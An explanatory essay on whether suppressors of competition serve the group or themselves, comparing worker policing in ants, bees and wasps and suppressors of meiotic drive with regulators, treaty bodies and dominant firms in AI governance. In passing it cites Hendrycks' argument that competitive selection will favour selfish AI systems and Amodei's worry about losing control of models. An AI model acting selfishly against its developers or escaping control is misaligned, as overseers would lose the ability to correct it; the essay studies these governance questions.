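# Who polices the policer? Self-interest among regulators, treaty powers and dominant firms in AI governance

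## What does it mean to ask who polices the policer?

Asking who polices the policer means asking whether a suppressor acts for the group or for itself, and what the group can do if it acts for itself. A suppressor is any actor or gene that limits competition among the members of a group. Policing is suppression by punishing a competitor or undoing its gains. In some species of ants, bees and wasps, for example, workers lay eggs of their own and the queen eats them. A government agency that withholds approval from a new AI model, as the US government began to do in 2026, similarly keeps a company from being rewarded for the money it spent to get ahead of its rivals. Both kinds of policing can also benefit the policer. The queen's sons replace the workers' sons, and an agency that decides which models reach the market gains staff, influence and the close attention of rich companies.

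### Why groups suppress competition

Members of a group compete with each other but also depend on the group doing well. In *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Frank (2003) argued that if members could not compete with each other, each could do better only by making the whole group do better. The 
textbook example is the production of eggs and sperm. A parent carries two copies of most genes and passes one to each offspring, and normally both copies have an equal chance of being passed on. Neither copy can gain on the other, so a gene leaves more copies only by helping its body have more offspring.

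Biologists use this idea to explain how larger living units came about. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a series of "major transitions". *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* recounts that after these transitions, things that used to reproduce alone could reproduce only as parts of something larger. The bacteria that became a component of complex cells are an example. Maynard Smith had argued in 1988 that each such step required suppressing disruptive competition at the level below.

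*Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) collects much of the evidence for this, which ranges from genes to societies. Many organisms inherit mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, from only one parent, and this keeps rival lines of mitochondria from competing within a cell. In animals, cells with damaged DNA often kill themselves before they can form a tumour. Elephants have several copies of TP53, a gene involved in this process, while humans have one, and elephants die of cancer less often than humans despite their size. Honeybee workers remove each other's eggs, and if a line of workers arises whose eggs escape removal, the colony can collapse. The paper also models several systems separately. Enforcement evolved in all of them over a wide range of conditions, though less readily where it placed a heavy burden on the enforcer.

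Some biologists think suppression mattered less. Jacobus Boomsma argues that it played a minimal role at the origin of the transitions, because the first multicellular bodies were clones and genetically identical cells have no conflicting interests. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, accepts this for bodies, but adds that clones had so little conflict only because earlier suppressors had already controlled cheating genes and rival mitochondria. He also thinks the first insect colonies had real conflicts, chiefly over who would replace the founding queen. The dispute is about origins, and Boomsma accepts that policing shaped colonies later. It matters less for AI, because competing companies are neither clones nor families and so cannot rely on relatedness to prevent conflict.

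Writers on AI want a suppressor for much the same reason. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among developers works like natural selection, so the AI systems that companies copy most will tend to be selfish unless people reduce the competitive pressure. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes a simpler version, a model of a development race. In each round a developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them to reach the market sooner, and ignoring them carries some probability of disaster. Fines for harmful AI are one way to change that choice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the competing developers, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are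 "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A suppressor could impose that requirement.

Szathmáry himself has joined the argument, but here the competitors to restrain are the AI systems, whoever built them. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished two ways AI systems could evolve: "breeder" scenarios, where people decide which systems reproduce, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where the environment does the selecting. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, their chief recommendation is that AI reproduction stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". Boudry replied that they overstate how close the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they invoked the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the damage could be irreversible. Even if they are right about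 the danger, whoever held absolute control would be a suppressor that nobody else could check.

The comparison with biology needs some care. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) extends the theory of selection at several levels to firms and AI agents, so it has formal defenders. But critics of the original list of transitions objected to its last entry, the step from primate to human societies, because people did not fuse into a higher-level individual the way cells did. AI companies have not done so either. A second difference, which seems to me at least as important for reasoning from insects to institutions, is that the suppressors biologists study today are the ones that survived.

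Groups with bad suppressors died out and other groups replaced them. But humanity has only one set of AI institutions at a time, and there are no rival worlds to replace ours if those institutions fail.

### Guardians and free riders

The Roman poet Juvenal, writing about husbands who put their wives under guard, asked who would guard the guards. Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who shared the 2007 Nobel prize for work on the design of economic rules, took up the question in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007). The lecture contrasts Juvenal with Plato, in whose *Republic* a speaker finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. If Juvenal is right, every guard needs another guard, and no finite number is enough.

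Hurwicz thought the regress could stop. Suppose guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 can then also watch guard 3, which closes the circle with three people. Hurwicz added that this works only if watching people makes them honest. The condition is important because three guards who agree to split the treasure can form the same circle. Hurwicz gave an example of such corruption, in which members of an agency took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials broke the chain with a sting operation. Hurwicz thought it reasonable to believe that they acted out of self-interest, because the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

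Hurwicz also pointed to voters, who can remove a supervisor and so give every supervisor a reason to keep subordinates honest. He thought there were also a few "intervenors", people with the power and the ethical standards to stop corruption below them. He claimed only that guarding the guardians is possible, which is enough to answer Juvenal but leaves open how often it happens. He described his evidence as "casual empiricism" and gave Prohibition as an example of a law that nobody managed to enforce.

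The officials behind the sting had something to gain from it. Without that, they would have faced a different obstacle, the second-order free-rider problem. An enforcer spends time or money, or takes on risk, while the benefits go to everyone, including people who did nothing. Someone who behaves well and leaves the punishing to others therefore does better than someone who behaves well and also punishes. The problem is called second-order because people shirk the job of punishing ordinary free riders, who shirk the common work. An AI company that paid to expose a rival's dangerous training run would bear the whole expense and share the added safety with all its other rivals.

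Policing can still evolve when enough of the benefit comes back to the policer. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, asked how groups of competing units come to suppress that competition, and his 2003 paper sets out the mathematics. Let r be a member's relatedness to its group, including itself, which is the degree to which they share genes beyond the population average. Without policing, and if competing has no direct cost, natural selection leads to a competition level of 1 − r and average success of r. In a group of ten unrelated members, r is 1/10, so competition destroys nine tenths of what the group could have had. A member who polices at cost c gains when r < 1 − c. In this group, policing therefore benefits the policer at any cost below 9/10, because competition has left so little to lose. Close relatives compete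 less even without policing, so they need it less. As Ågren and colleagues note, critics objected that the model's assumptions made policing particularly likely to evolve.

When Frank let members differ in strength, small differences were enough to make the strong invest much more in policing, while the weak soon stopped altogether. This happened because a given amount of policing uses up a smaller fraction of a strong member's resources. So the free-rider problem can be solved, but the solution tends to leave enforcement to those who are already powerful.

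### Two meanings of self-interest

Gaining from enforcement is weak evidence against an enforcer, because one who gained nothing would often give up. "Self-interested" can describe a trait that benefits both its bearer and the group, or one that benefits its bearer at the group's expense, and only the second is a reason for complaint.

Self-interested people can make rules that benefit everyone or rules that mainly benefit themselves. *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules* (Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki, 2017) proposes that rules reflect each party's power to enforce its wishes and how far the parties' interests overlap. When interests overlap substantially, selfish rule-makers can produce rules that benefit everyone. After a quarrel over a borrowed horse, for example, Cheyenne chiefs banned borrowing without permission and threatened to whip anyone who tried to keep the animals, a rule that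 horse owners in general could accept. Among the Kachin of highland Burma, villagers under a ranking chief who was not their kin owed him a hind limb of every four-footed animal they killed. Headmen in Kachin networks whose lineages counted as equals received no such tribute. This comparison suggests that ranking chiefs received the meat because they had the power to demand it.

Some suppression neither helps nor harms the group as a whole. In Frank's simplest model of insect policing, workers eat other workers' eggs, and the queen's sons replace the lost males. Reproduction shifts from the workers to the queen, but the colony need not become more productive.

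Genes have no motives, and Frank warns that even talk of a gene's "interests" can mislead. A gene that suppresses a cheating gene spreads because of an immediate advantage, whatever it later does for the species. The people in an agency do have motives, usually several at once, and can sincerely support a policy that happens to enrich them. Karpf (2026), a critic of technology executives, writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that he believes Amodei's concern about AI is genuine, and also that every part of Amodei's plan for slowing AI development would benefit Anthropic. Because both can be true, evidence about a policer's sincerity is little help in judging whether its policy is self-serving. The policy's effects on the policer and on everyone else are easier to check.

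### Three questions to ask of any suppressor

Asking who polices the policer means asking whether the policer gains, whether the group gains, and whether anyone can still restrain or replace the policer. These questions can have different answers, so each needs its own evidence.

The queen gains by eating workers' eggs, because her own son carries half of her genes and a worker's son carries a quarter on average. It is less clear whether the colony gains, since replacing one male with another adds nothing by itself. The colony would gain if workers who could not breed did more work for it instead, but Frank wrote in 2003 that nobody had shown this happening in the parallel case of workers policing each other. Workers could restrain the queen, since they greatly outnumber her and can be dangerous to queens. In some stingless bees, around a fifth of female larvae develop into queens, and the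 workers kill them as they emerge.

When an agency blocks an AI model, its officials may gain a larger budget, protection from blame, or perhaps a future job at a company they treated well. The public is safer if the model was dangerous, but if it was harmless, the public loses a useful product and the company's competitors gain time. The effects can also differ between groups, since a rule can benefit established AI companies and leave their customers worse off, or protect one country at the expense of others. Courts, legislatures and voters can restrain an agency if they can see what it decided and why.

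Replacing a suppressor may be harder than restraining it. In Frank's model, policing can lead members to put more effort into competing, because some of it goes into evading the police. He compares them to deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure suits the depths but makes them burst at the surface. Even if the police are corrupt, a group that has adapted to them could do very badly if they suddenly disappeared.

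Several kinds of actor could police AI. National agencies can test models or decide on their release. A treaty body could inspect what states and companies do, and the leading states could set terms for the rest. Dominant firms already set rules for their customers and have a say in the standards their rivals must meet. Amodei's plan, as Karpf summarises it, combines several of these: outside evaluators inside every leading company, a common regime for AI companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Karpf objects that the industry would be policing itself, and that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are in the banks only because governments put them there. But governments are slow. Amodei (2026) complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can change beyond recognition in the years Congress may need to act. Until it acts, the companies make the decisions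 by default. The remaining candidate is whoever controls compute, the chips and data centres that AI runs on. Such an actor does not need to inspect a competitor's model, because a company without chips cannot train one.

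## Do insects that police their nestmates serve the colony or themselves?

Insects that eat their nestmates' eggs almost certainly benefit genetically, since natural selection would otherwise have removed the habit. Whether the colony also benefits depends on how they do. The relatedness explanation is that the egg-eater makes room for a male who shares more of its genes. The efficiency explanation is that workers who lay eggs neglect their work, so stopping them helps everyone in the nest. The selfish explanation is that the egg-eater makes room for its own eggs. All three can hold in the same nest, but only the efficiency explanation implies that the colony is better off.

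### How closely workers are related to the colony's males

In ants, bees and wasps, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males, so females carry two copies of each gene and males carry one. This system is called haplodiploidy. In most species the workers cannot mate but have working ovaries, so they can lay eggs that become males. The queen also lays male eggs, and the colony can raise only a limited number of them.

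A worker is more likely to share a given gene copy with her own son than with her brother, the queen's son. Her son receives one of her two copies at random, so the chance that he has a particular one is 0.5. Her brother has no father and gets all his genes from their mother, the queen. The chance that the worker's copy came from the queen is 0.5, and the chance that the queen gave him the same copy is also 0.5, so the chance that he shares it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

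How closely a worker is related to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen mated with. If she mated with k males, and each fathered an equal share of the workers, two workers have the same father with probability 1/k. A male has only one copy of each gene, so workers with the same father inherit identical genes from him. Fathers supply half of each worker's genes, so this adds 1/(2k) to the workers' relatedness. The half from their mother adds 1/4. Workers are therefore related to each other by 1/4 + 1/(2k), and to each other's sons by half of that, 1/8 + 1/(4k).

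| Males the queen mated with (k) | Worker's own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A worker that eats a nestmate's egg so that the colony raises one of the queen's instead swaps a nephew for a brother. The worker loses 0.125 in relatedness if the queen mated once and gains 0.1 if she mated ten times. It breaks even at two matings, so on relatedness alone workers should police in species whose queens mate with three or more males. Honeybee queens do, and biologists first found workers policing each other in honeybees.

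Fathers rarely sire equal shares of the offspring, so biologists replace k with an effective number of fathers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp* (Wenseleers, Badcock and colleagues, 2005) studied the red wasp. In nests with two fathers, the leading male had sired 68 per cent of the offspring on average, which gives an effective number of about 1.8. Across all 20 colonies the effective number was 1.5, low enough that workers were on average more closely related to their nephews than to their brothers.

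However often a queen has mated, she is twice as closely related to her own sons as to her workers' sons, so she gains by policing if it takes her little effort. But the size of the nest limits her. The species with policing queens listed in *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004) all live in small colonies. A honeybee queen can have up to 50,000 workers, too many for her to watch, and the workers do the policing instead.

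The selfish explanation depends on the first column of relatedness in the table. For every value of k, a worker is more closely related to her own son than to any other male, so she would do best to eat a nestmate's egg and replace it with her own.

### What laying workers cost the colony

The efficiency explanation holds only if laying workers burden the colony, and in several species they do. According to measurements collected by Wenseleers and colleagues, dominance contests in queenless colonies of one ant reduced the time workers spent on the brood by 15 per cent. In three species of wasp, queenless colonies with laying workers were 50, 74 and 75 per cent as productive as colonies of the same size with a queen. Observers of one of these wasps, the prairie yellowjacket, never saw laying workers forage, and when active these workers were either laying or harassing others. However, the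 wasp colonies had lost their queen as well as gained laying workers, and either change could have lowered output.

Policing might also help the colony by making it pointless for workers to lay. Wenseleers and colleagues modelled a colony without a queen or police, in which output falls in proportion to the number of laying workers. They found that natural selection leads to a fraction 1 − r of the workers laying, where r is their relatedness, as Frank also found for competition in groups without policing. Full sisters have an r of 0.75, so even among them a quarter should lay. When nestmates eat most of the eggs, workers gain less from laying, and over many generations selection favours those who do not try. In honeybee colonies only 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of workers have active ovaries, although most of them are half-sisters, and in the common wasp about 1 per cent do. These low figures fit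 the idea that workers who give up breeding do more for the colony, but they don't show how much work those workers do.

Policing may also benefit the workers without making the colony more productive. Workers' eggs are all male, and a worker is on average more closely related to her sisters than to her brothers. By eating male eggs early, workers can shift the colony towards raising new queens while wasting few resources.

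### The dispute over relatedness

*Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) tested the relatedness and efficiency explanations using their different predictions about who the males' mothers are. If relatedness drives policing, workers should produce the males in colonies with a single queen who mated once, and the queen should produce them if she mated many times. If lost labour drives policing, the number of matings should make no difference.

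The study used genetic data on 50 species (16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps) and corrected for shared ancestry, since closely related species are not independent cases. In 72 per cent of the species, workers produced less than a tenth of the males. Workers did not produce a larger share of the males in species where they were more closely related to each other's sons. If anything, their share was smaller, though the trend could easily be chance (p = 0.13). In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, so relatedness gave them no reason to police. In 30 of these 43, workers still produced less than a tenth of the males.

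I think the comparison of those 43 species is stronger evidence than the lack of a correlation. Hammond and Keller estimated that the more sensitive of their analyses had a little over a 60 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could well have missed one. They also claimed only that relatedness could not explain the pattern by itself, not that it was irrelevant.

In 2006 Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared 90 species and found support for the relatedness explanation instead. Where workers were less closely related, policing was more common and fewer of the adult males were workers' sons. Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues, including Wenseleers, later criticised this kind of evidence in *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction* (2011). They pointed out that groups of species whose queens mate more often may differ in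 many other ways, any of which could be the real cause.

Comparing colonies within one species avoids much of this problem. Some saxon wasp queens mate once and others several times, and an early study of nine colonies found that workers policed only under queens with several mates. Bonckaert and colleagues repeated the test on 11 Danish colonies that had a queen, and found no link between relatedness and the proportion of males produced by workers. That proportion varied with the season and the place in the nest, with workers producing about 57 per cent of the males in small cells and 10 per cent of those in large ones. The workers probably could not tell how often their mother had mated, because the chemicals on their bodies did not vary reliably with the number of fathers.

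This counts against the idea that workers adjust their policing to the family they find themselves in. Relatedness may still have shaped each species' fixed habits over a long time, which is how Wenseleers and colleagues interpret their results from the red wasp. Red wasp queens have few effective mates, and 11 per cent of the males were workers' sons, compared with less than 1 per cent in related species with more mates. About a third of the red wasp workers' eggs lasted a day, while in the common wasp none of 120 did. But the common wasp has an effective mate number of 1.9, almost exactly where relatedness gives workers no preference either way. Hornet queens mate about once, yet their workers produce no males at all, so something besides relatedness must be involved in both species.

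Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of worker policing*, complained that the relatedness explanation had become hard to refute. Biologists had found worker policing in every species studied whose queens mate with several males, and counted this as support for the explanation. They had also found it in about a fifth of the species whose queens mate once, but attributed it to efficiency in those cases. Some researchers also inferred policing from a shortage of workers' sons, although the workers might not have been laying eggs.

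Their own contribution was a model of how a new gene for policing spreads. Let p(z) be the share of males that are the queen's sons when a fraction z of workers police, and let E(z) be the colony's output compared with a colony without police. While the gene is rare, two kinds of colony decide its fate. In one, an ordinary queen has mated with one male who carries it and k − 1 who do not, so 1/k of her workers police. In the other, the queen herself carries one copy and her mates carry none, so half of her workers police. If one copy is enough to make a worker police, the gene spreads when

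½ [p(1/k) + p(1/2)] × E(1/k) × E(1/2) > 2 − E(1/2) − [1 − p(1/k)] × E(1/k)

If policing has no effect on output, every E equals 1 and the condition reduces to p(1/2) > p(1/k). More police give the queen a larger share, so this holds when 1/2 > 1/k, which is the old rule that k must exceed 2.

Very small changes in output overturn the rule. Suppose that the queen produces 93 per cent of the males when a third of the workers police, 95 per cent when half do and 99 per cent when all do. The gene still spreads under a queen who mated once if policing raises the colony's output by 0.7 per cent, and it fails under a queen who mated three times if policing lowers output by 0.4 per cent. Olejarz and colleagues think that policing is bound to have some effect on output. Police spend energy, destroy potential offspring and sometimes eat the wrong eggs, but they may also remove weak eggs or discourage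 laying. So researchers cannot tell who benefits by counting a queen's matings unless they also measure output, and reliable measurements are scarce.

### Police that lay eggs

Comparing species also cannot show which worker ate which egg, so researchers have to watch the nest. The buff-tailed bumblebee, *Bombus terrestris*, is a good species to watch because the other two explanations are weak for it. Its queens mate once, so workers are more closely related to their nephews than to their brothers, and an earlier experiment found that egg-laying workers did the colony little or no harm.

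Zanette, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Reproductive Conflict in Bumblebees and the Evolution of Worker Policing*, put numbered discs on all the bees in ten colonies and recorded which ones laid eggs and which ones ate them over 133.5 hours. Once workers had begun to lay, they produced 69 per cent of the eggs. Two thirds of their eggs disappeared within 20 minutes, and only about 7 per cent escaped being eaten. The queen ate about half of the lost eggs, workers seen laying ate 28 per cent and other workers ate 23 per cent. No bee was seen eating from a cell known to hold the queen's eggs. In line with these observations, genetic tests showed that about 9 per cent of the adult males were workers' sons.

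Most of the workers that ate eggs could lay their own, as dissection found active ovaries in 17 of 22 egg-eaters, compared with 36 of 96 other workers. Queens' and workers' male eggs hatched equally often in an incubator, so the egg-eaters were not just removing bad eggs. Zanette and colleagues concluded that policing in this species almost certainly began as competition between workers over whose sons the colony would raise. The five egg-eaters with inactive ovaries fit this explanation less well, though they may have been preparing to lay later.

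I find the safety of the queen's eggs harder to explain. A worker who only wanted room for her own sons should eat the queen's male eggs first, because brothers are the least related to her of the three kinds of male. The researchers tested what protects these eggs by moving eggs between wax cells. Workers destroyed all 24 cells in which both wax and eggs came from workers, but only 67 to 83 per cent when either came from a queen. Queens therefore seem to leave a chemical mark on their eggs and cells. It is unclear why workers don't ignore this mark, but their rivalry mainly benefits the queen, who lays under a third of the eggs and ends up with about nine tenths of the males.

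Wasps raise their young in separate cells and have few spare cells, so a wasp that eats an egg may also gain somewhere to lay. For *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris* (2005), Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks filmed eight colonies for 16 hours each. Workers laid about half of the male eggs. By the final check, 91 per cent of the workers' eggs were gone, compared with 4 per cent of the queen's. Averaged across colonies, the queen did about half of the egg-eating, but her share ranged from none in one colony to all in another.

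The wasps also attacked nestmates who were trying to lay. Workers stopped 43 of 299 attempts and the queen stopped 19. In five cases the attacking worker had just laid an egg herself. The researchers suggested calling this "corrupt worker policing", after police officers who abuse their authority for personal gain, and the comparison has since appeared in game-theoretic models of corrupt enforcers. But five cases are not many, and four came from one colony. The workers were unmarked, so nobody could tell how many of the other attackers were also laying.

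Bonckaert, Tofilski and colleagues (2010), in *Co-occurrence of three types of egg policing in the Norwegian wasp*, solved this by tagging the workers. They filmed four colonies of a related species for 264 hours in total. Tagged workers ate 21 eggs laid by workers. Workers who laid eggs themselves ate 13 of these, although they made up only 8 per cent of the workforce. Of the 13 emptied cells, the eater laid in four, the queen in four and another worker in one. The other four were still empty when filming stopped.

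Selfishness does not explain all of the policing in these nests. Workers who were never seen to lay ate the other eight eggs, and the researchers estimated that about two thirds of the workers who policed were not breeding. Both layers and non-layers ate workers' eggs more readily than the queen's, and within a day the colonies had lost 44 per cent of the workers' eggs and 8 per cent of the queen's. A wasp who polices to benefit her own sons can therefore still increase the queen's share of the eggs. Films like these show who gained a place to lay, but not whether the colony raised more young. Finding that out would require comparing similar colonies with and without policing.

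### When the queen is gone

A policing queen does not always stop workers from producing males. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* reports that workers of this species, from the American tropics, had produced about 85 per cent of the males tested, even though at least four of the five colonies still had a queen. Workers can also kill the queen. Bonckaert and colleagues collected 23 saxon wasp nests in Denmark and found that 12 had no queen. They suspected that workers had killed some of the missing queens, since this is common in that group of wasps.

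Conflict continues after the queen is removed, because the workers compete to breed in her place. Stroeymeyt, Brunner and Heinze (2007) used that competition to find out what policing ants stood to gain, in *"Selfish worker policing" controls worker reproduction in a Temnothorax ant*. They split several colonies of the small ant *Temnothorax unifasciatus* in two, leaving the queen in one half. In the queenless halves, workers fought to establish a ranking, and several top-ranked workers began to lay eggs. The researchers then reunited the halves, so that each colony had a queen and some workers who had started to breed.

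The attacks on these workers came from a few particular fellow workers, not from the queen or the colony at large. The attackers struck rarely and did no damage, but they picked out the egg-layers, most of whom stopped behaving aggressively. To check whether the colony also policed by eating eggs, the researchers dyed queens' and workers' eggs different colours and placed them in groups that had a queen. The ants did not selectively remove the workers' eggs, so there was no sign of the shared policing seen in honeybees.

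While the queen was present in *Temnothorax unifasciatus* colonies, the workers that attacked others could have been mistaken for her guards, because they kept other workers from breeding and did not visibly breed themselves. When researchers later removed the queen, most of the attackers became fertile. Their attacks need not have evolved as a way of securing a turn to breed, however, since high rank may make an ant both aggressive and quick to breed. *Worker dominance and policing in the ant Temnothorax unifasciatus* (Brunner and Heinze, 2009) returned to the species and acknowledged that dominance and policing are difficult to tell apart and often occur together.

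## Do genes that suppress cheating genes act for the organism?

A gene that suppresses a cheating gene spreads because it helps its own copies, and the organism usually benefits as a side effect. The cheating gene, called a meiotic driver, gets into more than its fair half of a parent's eggs or sperm. Drivers can spread even when they harm the animals that carry them, yet in most of the sexual species biologists have checked, most genes still have an equal chance of reaching the next generation.

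*The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways in which drivers cheat. A male house mouse with one copy of the t-haplotype, a block of genes that are inherited together, passes it to 90 to 100 per cent of his offspring, because sperm without it swim badly. In some fungi, a driver makes a poison that reaches all the developing spores and an antidote that stays in the spores with the driver, so only spores without the driver die. A maize driver pulls its chromosome towards the end of the dividing cell that will become the egg, so 70 to 83 per cent of offspring inherit it without anything being killed.

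### How a driver spreads and a suppressor follows

A hypothetical driver works only in males. A male with one copy passes it to 90 per cent of his sperm instead of the usual 50 per cent, while a female with one copy passes it to half of her eggs. One copy does no harm, but animals with two copies are sterile. While the driver is rare, almost no animal inherits two copies, so the sterility hardly slows its spread. Averaged over both sexes, a copy has a 70 per cent chance of reaching each offspring, compared with 50 per cent for an ordinary gene, so the number of carriers grows by 40 per cent a generation.

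As the driver becomes common, more animals inherit it from both parents and are sterile. The driver stops spreading when sterility removes as many copies as cheating adds. This happens when 60 per cent of sperm and a third of eggs carry it. From then on, a fifth of the animals born (0.6 × 1/3) are sterile.

Suppose a mutation on another chromosome creates a suppressor, a gene that makes the split fair again in any male that has it. Geneticists call such a gene unlinked because animals inherit it independently of the driver. Without the suppressor, a male with one copy of the driver passes it to 90 of every 100 offspring. A third of those 90 also receive it from their mother, so 30 of the 100 offspring are sterile and 70 are fertile. With the suppressor, he passes the driver to only 50, so about 17 are sterile and about 83 are fertile.

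The suppressor still reaches only half of these offspring, as any fair gene would. It gains because more of the offspring that inherit it can breed. Their siblings without the suppressor are just as likely to be fertile, but the ordinary version of the gene gets this benefit less often, because most males with the driver have no suppressor. Descendants with the suppressor are also less likely than average to carry the driver, which protects their own offspring. The suppressor has no effect in females or in males without the driver. Averaged over all its carriers, it spreads by about 9 per cent a generation while it is rare.

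Once the suppressor is common, the driver no longer gets into extra sperm but still makes animals with two copies sterile, so it declines, and so does the sterility. This benefits the whole population, but that isn't why the suppressor spreads. A mutation that prevented sterility only in other animals' descendants would have no advantage.

A wild population of fruit flies shows a similar advantage. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) crossed 90 strains from North Carolina with flies carrying a driver that kills rival sperm. Two strains probably lacked the stretch of DNA that the driver attacks. Of the other 88, 74 carried something that reduced the driver's share of the offspring from 100 per cent to below 90. They traced one strong suppressor to the X chromosome, whereas the driver is on chromosome 2. Males with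 the driver had an average of 225 offspring if they also had this suppressor and 104 if they did not, probably because it saved their sperm. However, suppressors are also common in some places without the driver, such as Texas, so they may not all have spread by opposing it.

### The parliament of genes

The biologist Egbert Leigh made a general argument from this mechanism in his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*. A cheating gene harms most other genes in the same body, so selection would favour a mutation in almost any of them if it suppressed the cheat. Because these genes far outnumber the cheat, one of them will probably produce a suppressor. Leigh called them a "parliament of genes". Scientia's *How Ecosystems are Built*, a profile of Leigh, describes fair segregation as a "moral" rule that "evolved without consciousness".

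Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested the argument with mathematical models. The cheats in these models gain by distorting a trait, such as the ratio of daughters to sons. Only a few genes, which Leigh called a "cabal", benefit from the distortion, and the rest of the genome bears the cost. Let k be the strength of the distortion, t(k) the cheat's advantage in transmission and c(k) the fraction of offspring that its carrier loses. In a large population that mates at random, the cheat spreads when

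c(k) < t(k) × [1 − c(k)]

The left side is the cheat's loss from its carriers' lower fertility or survival, and the right side is its gain from cheating. Scott and West then added an unlinked suppressor that silences the cheat completely. The suppressor reduces its carrier's offspring by a fixed fraction, but only when the cheat is present. It spreads when this reduction is less than c(k). Weak cheats therefore escape suppression but do little damage, while strong ones cause suppressors to spread and eliminate them. In most conditions, stronger cheats disappear sooner.

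Cheats also tend to evolve towards the strength at which suppressors spread. For example, let t(k) = k and c(k) = k/2, and suppose that a suppressor reduces its carrier's number of offspring by a tenth. Suppressors then spread once k exceeds 0.2. A cheat that stayed just below 0.2 would escape suppression, but a slightly stronger version always leaves more copies than a weaker one until k reaches 1. Natural selection favours the version that leaves more copies now, even though this leads to the cheat's elimination.

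This result assumes that a suppressor soon appears. Scott and West dropped that assumption in a second set of models, in which new cheats and new suppressors keep arising by mutation. If every gene is equally likely to produce either one, and the cabal makes up a fraction θ of the genome, the average distortion over time is about kθ/(1 − θ). In human females, the genes that would gain from producing more daughters make up about 4 per cent of the genome, so on average they would cause only about 4 per cent of the distortion they could produce unopposed.

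The models are less informative about whether suppression serves the organism. Scott and West define the individual's interest as the interest of the majority of its genes, so the claim that a majority of genes acts for the individual is partly true by definition. Their models also leave out drivers that disable rival sperm without distorting any trait, like the one in the worked case above.

### Neighbours of the driver

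For drivers of that kind, suppression need not come from the majority. Genes close to the driver's position on the chromosome are usually inherited with either the driver or the ordinary version of the gene. In the worked case, a suppressor that arises beside the driver will die out, because it removes the driver's advantage and remains tied to the sterility. A suppressor that arises beside the ordinary version never loses its place in the sperm to the driver, and its carriers are never sterile because they never have two copies of the driver. Since a fifth of all animals are sterile, this suppressor spreads by 25 per cent a generation, almost three times as fast as the suppressor on another chromosome.

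Whether a suppressor is more likely to come from a site next to the driver or from one on another chromosome depends on the driver's strength. Suppose the driver reaches a fraction (1 + δ)/2 of a carrier's eggs and sperm, averaged over the two sexes, and harms only animals with two copies. A new suppressor on another chromosome is then about 2δ times as likely to take hold as one right next to the driver. If the driver works in only one sex, δ cannot exceed 0.5, so a site next to it is at least as likely to supply the suppressor as any single site on another chromosome.

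But there are many more distant sites. In a species with n chromosomes of equal length, and no exchange of genes between paired chromosomes, suppression is more likely to come from another chromosome when

n > 1 + 1/(2δ)

In the worked case δ is 0.4, so three chromosomes are enough. For a weak driver with a δ of 0.05, the species would need at least 12. These numbers are smaller in real species, because paired chromosomes exchange pieces, which separates neighbouring genes. Most of the suppression of strong drivers therefore comes from Leigh's majority, but this is often not true of weak drivers.

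The majority of genes is less effective at suppressing a driver when suppression harms the organism. If a suppressor in the worked case reduced its carriers' offspring by a tenth, it would fail to spread on another chromosome but would still spread beside the ordinary version of the driver. This resembles the second-order free-rider problem, because each distant gene would gain too little from suppression to make up for the lost offspring. The few genes that gain the most then suppress the driver, and the organism benefits only because those genes happen to be there.

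Some suppressors come from the driver itself. In *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II*, Tao, Araripe and colleagues (2007) found that a copy of a driver on a fruit fly's X chromosome had landed on another chromosome, where it suppressed the original. According to Presgraves and colleagues, the copy produces small pieces of RNA that silence the original.

### Drivers that escape suppression

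*Drosophila pseudoobscura*, a fruit fly of western North America, has an X chromosome called Sex-Ratio that seems to be an exception to the parliament of genes. Males that carry it father only daughters, because it destroys the sperm that would produce sons. Males become scarce where it is common, so a suppressor gene that restored sons should spread quickly.

This has happened in a related species. *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) describes how a driver called Paris spread out of southeast Africa over about two decades, with suppressors following only a few years later. Sex-Ratio, however, is more than a million years old, and up to about 30 per cent of X chromosomes near the US-Mexico border carry it. Large surveys between the 1940s and the 2010s found no suppressors. The species with Sex-Ratio can evolve suppressors, since its Colombian subspecies completely suppresses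 a different driver.

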